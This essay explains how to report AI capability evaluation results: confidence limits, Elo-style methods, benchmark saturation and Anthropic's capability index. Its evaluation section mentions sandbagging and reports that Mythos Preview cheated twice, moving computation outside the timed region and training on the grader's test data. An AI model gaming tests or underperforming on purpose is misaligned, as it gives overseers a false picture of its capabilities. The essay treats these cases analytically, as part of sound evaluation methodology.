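The rule of three assumes that the attempts are independent. If 300 failures are 30 results each repeated ten times, the upper limit is 9.5%, not 1%. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview 250 attempts at exploiting Firefox, starting from 50 different categories of crash. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, so these attempts amounted to far fewer than 250 independent tests.

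The limit also applies only to the average success rate on tasks like those in the test. An average of 1% could mean a 1% chance on every task, or certain success on one task in a hundred. In the second case, an attacker who can choose the target would look for the task that is certain to succeed.

Better tools can also turn failures into successes. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up a low-level program. Anthropic treats making the program 200 times faster as equivalent to eight hours of work, and 300 times faster as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 fell short of the eight-hour mark, at 190 times, when it used Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427 times and passed the 40-hour mark.

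Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two bugs that were easiest to exploit. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects Sonnet 4.6 had recognized these bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone. Some of its failures may therefore have come from focusing on the wrong bugs, which better instructions could have corrected.

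Testers can make mistakes too. Anthropic found that it had marked some successful Cybench submissions as failures, and that a bug had restricted some models to a fifth of the text they could handle. A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of this when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1 in internal use. The formula for the upper limit doesn't account for any of these problems, so the limit can be too low.

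Evaluators also have to check successes, because cheating can make a lower limit too high. In one test, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in another it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores.

### Five ways to report a result

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and a model fails all 30 of its attempts. EPR implies a success rate of 0.95% and CPR implies 1.4%, both well below 5%. But the 95% upper confidence limit is 9.5%, so the results don't rule out a rate above 5%. EPR's figure is lower than that limit because, with its usual threshold, EPR is an upper limit with only 25% confidence.

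A perfect score can be just as misleading. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its rating is 900 points above the difficulty of the test. A model that solves 30 items out of 30 gets an EPR lead of 806 and appears safe, while one that solves 100 out of 100 gets 1,016 and appears dangerous. Neither model attempted anything that hard, and their leads differ only because one test was longer.

IRT with a prior can give an interval with a lower and an upper limit, but the upper limit depends mostly on the prior. After 30 correct answers out of 30, a bell-curve prior centred on the items' difficulty, with a standard deviation of one logit, gives a 90% interval from about 284 to 607 Elo points above the items. Doubling the prior's standard deviation changes the interval to about 406 to 984, raising the lower limit by about 120 points and the upper limit by about 380.

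An evaluator could instead report only that, with 95% confidence, the model is at least 390 points above the items, and that the test sets no upper limit on its rating. The table compares this open-ended report with the alternatives. All values except the accuracies are Elo points relative to the items' difficulty.

| Method | 30 correct out of 30 | 0 correct out of 30 | Choices that affect the result | Risk of false reassurance |
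|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a 95% limit | 100%, at least 90.5% | 0%, at most 9.5% | Confidence level, number of independent results | Low if readers see the limit |
| EPR | 806 | −806 | Threshold, what counts as one result | High |
| CPR | 738 | −738 | Imaginary opponent, what counts as one result | High |
| IRT with the narrower prior | 284 to 607 | −607 to −284 | Width and centre of the prior | Moderate, or high without the interval |
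| Open-ended report | At least 390 | At most −390 | Confidence level, number of independent results | Low |

All five methods give a result for perfect and zero scores, but none can separate two models that solved every item on the same test. For a safety decision, accuracy with a limit and the open-ended report are better because they show what the test left unknown. Accuracy also doesn't require item difficulties or assume that success follows the Elo curve.

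### What developers do when tests saturate

Anthropic once used a set of automated tasks to rule out dangerous levels of AI research ability. A model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to speed up research greatly. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the best human results on all of them. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that a model was below the company's safety thresholds. It stopped reporting the tasks scored from 0 to 1, because recent models all did similarly well on them, but kept some with open-ended scores for comparison. It did not run any of the tasks for Mythos 5.1 in September.

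Other tests had already saturated. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* quotes Anthropic on Opus 4.6 and cybersecurity: "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression." *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a similar point about OpenAI's o3 and biological weapons. OpenAI said that one of its four biology tests was reaching saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. Such scores can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability and may suggest that it has one.

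Once its tests were saturated, Anthropic had to rely more on judgment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of the autonomy evaluations were already saturated by the time of Opus 4.6. The most important evidence about Mythos Preview was Anthropic's experience using it for everyday work, where it didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents, but it didn't.

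Daily use covers more kinds of work than a benchmark can, but outsiders can't easily check the impressions a developer forms from it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good, but wants Anthropic to state which results on its biology tests would have crossed the threshold. Stating this in advance would be especially useful for saturated tests, because evaluators can otherwise explain away each new high score.

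In simulated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. The simulated targets are a good reason for doubt, since fooling them may be easier than fooling real people. Saturation alone is a weaker reason, because a saturated test still gives a lower bound on a model's ability, though not an upper one.

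Anthropic has also built a harder test, CoBench, from real problems its engineers solved. A model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from before the solution and has to find the cause of the problem. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, so a lower score is evidence against that ability, although the 85% figure is itself a judgment. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, even though Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. This is possibly because Mythos 5.1 ended its investigations sooner, so its score may understate its ability.

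### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores cannot be compared with Epoch's public ones. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and the shortage of harder ones made the model's score uncertain.

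In September, Mythos 5.1 had an index value of 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The interval extends 3.8 points below the estimate and 7.0 above it, as we would expect when a model has few hard benchmarks to fail. Opus 5 was 1.25 points lower. That gap is far smaller than the width of either model's interval, so these figures don't clearly show which model is better.

Anthropic calculates the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. A simple average would vary only half as much across subsets of this size as across entirely new sets of benchmarks, so the published intervals may be too narrow. Refitting also can't show how a model would do on benchmarks harder than any in the collection.

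Anthropic uses the index mainly to see whether progress is speeding up. It fits one straight line to its best models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the three results for Mythos Preview.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
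| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The ratio of the slopes is below, at or well above two, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic treated none of these values as decisive, because a steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Its staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress.

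An overall index can also miss the capability that matters for a decision. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes Model 2, an unreleased system that was only 1.5 index points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 but did much better than earlier models on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic didn't give it many general skills because it was meant only for internal use. For a decision about automated research, the specific test is more relevant than the index.

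By November, the evidence on acceleration was close to the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3, so METR's results don't rule out a doubling. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

### Why keep an estimate at all?

Trend lines need a value for each model, and limits are poor substitutes for it. A lower limit depends on the number of items as well as on ability, so a better model can appear worse because it took a shorter test. Upper limits also cause false alarms when tests are short. After ten failures in ten attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 26%, even for a model that could never succeed.

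*Over eight months of progress in two* uses the public index to argue that Anthropic recently made half a year's normal progress in two months. Later index values can test such a claim. By September, Anthropic's newer models were above the old trend by about the same margin as Mythos Preview. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and not the start of faster growth, which it could not have determined from a list of lower limits.

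The sizes of the gaps on such an index still depend on the curve an analyst chooses. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that other curves can fit benchmark results equally well and would change the distances between models. The overall pattern would change little, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, but small changes in slope are less trustworthy. Ranks are no better for measuring progress, because a company could make progress look faster by releasing one large improvement as a hundred small ones.

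A good report would therefore include the estimate and both limits, and note when either limit is missing. An evaluator can then use the estimate for trends and the relevant limit for a safety decision.

A perfect score sets no upper limit on a model's rating, but failures on harder items can. Suppose a model solves all 30 items with a difficulty of 1000, which puts its rating at 1390 or more with 95% confidence. If it then solves 6 of 30 items with a difficulty of 2000 and fails the other 24, the results on the harder items alone give an estimate of 1759 and a 90% interval from about 1600 to 1898.

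Such items take a lot of skilled work to produce. Timing two experts on each of 40 forty-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and new models may saturate the test soon after it is finished. Tasks with open-ended scores, such as how much faster a program runs, may stay useful for longer because they have no perfect score. But evaluators must still decide what score would indicate danger. Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one, yet Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers.
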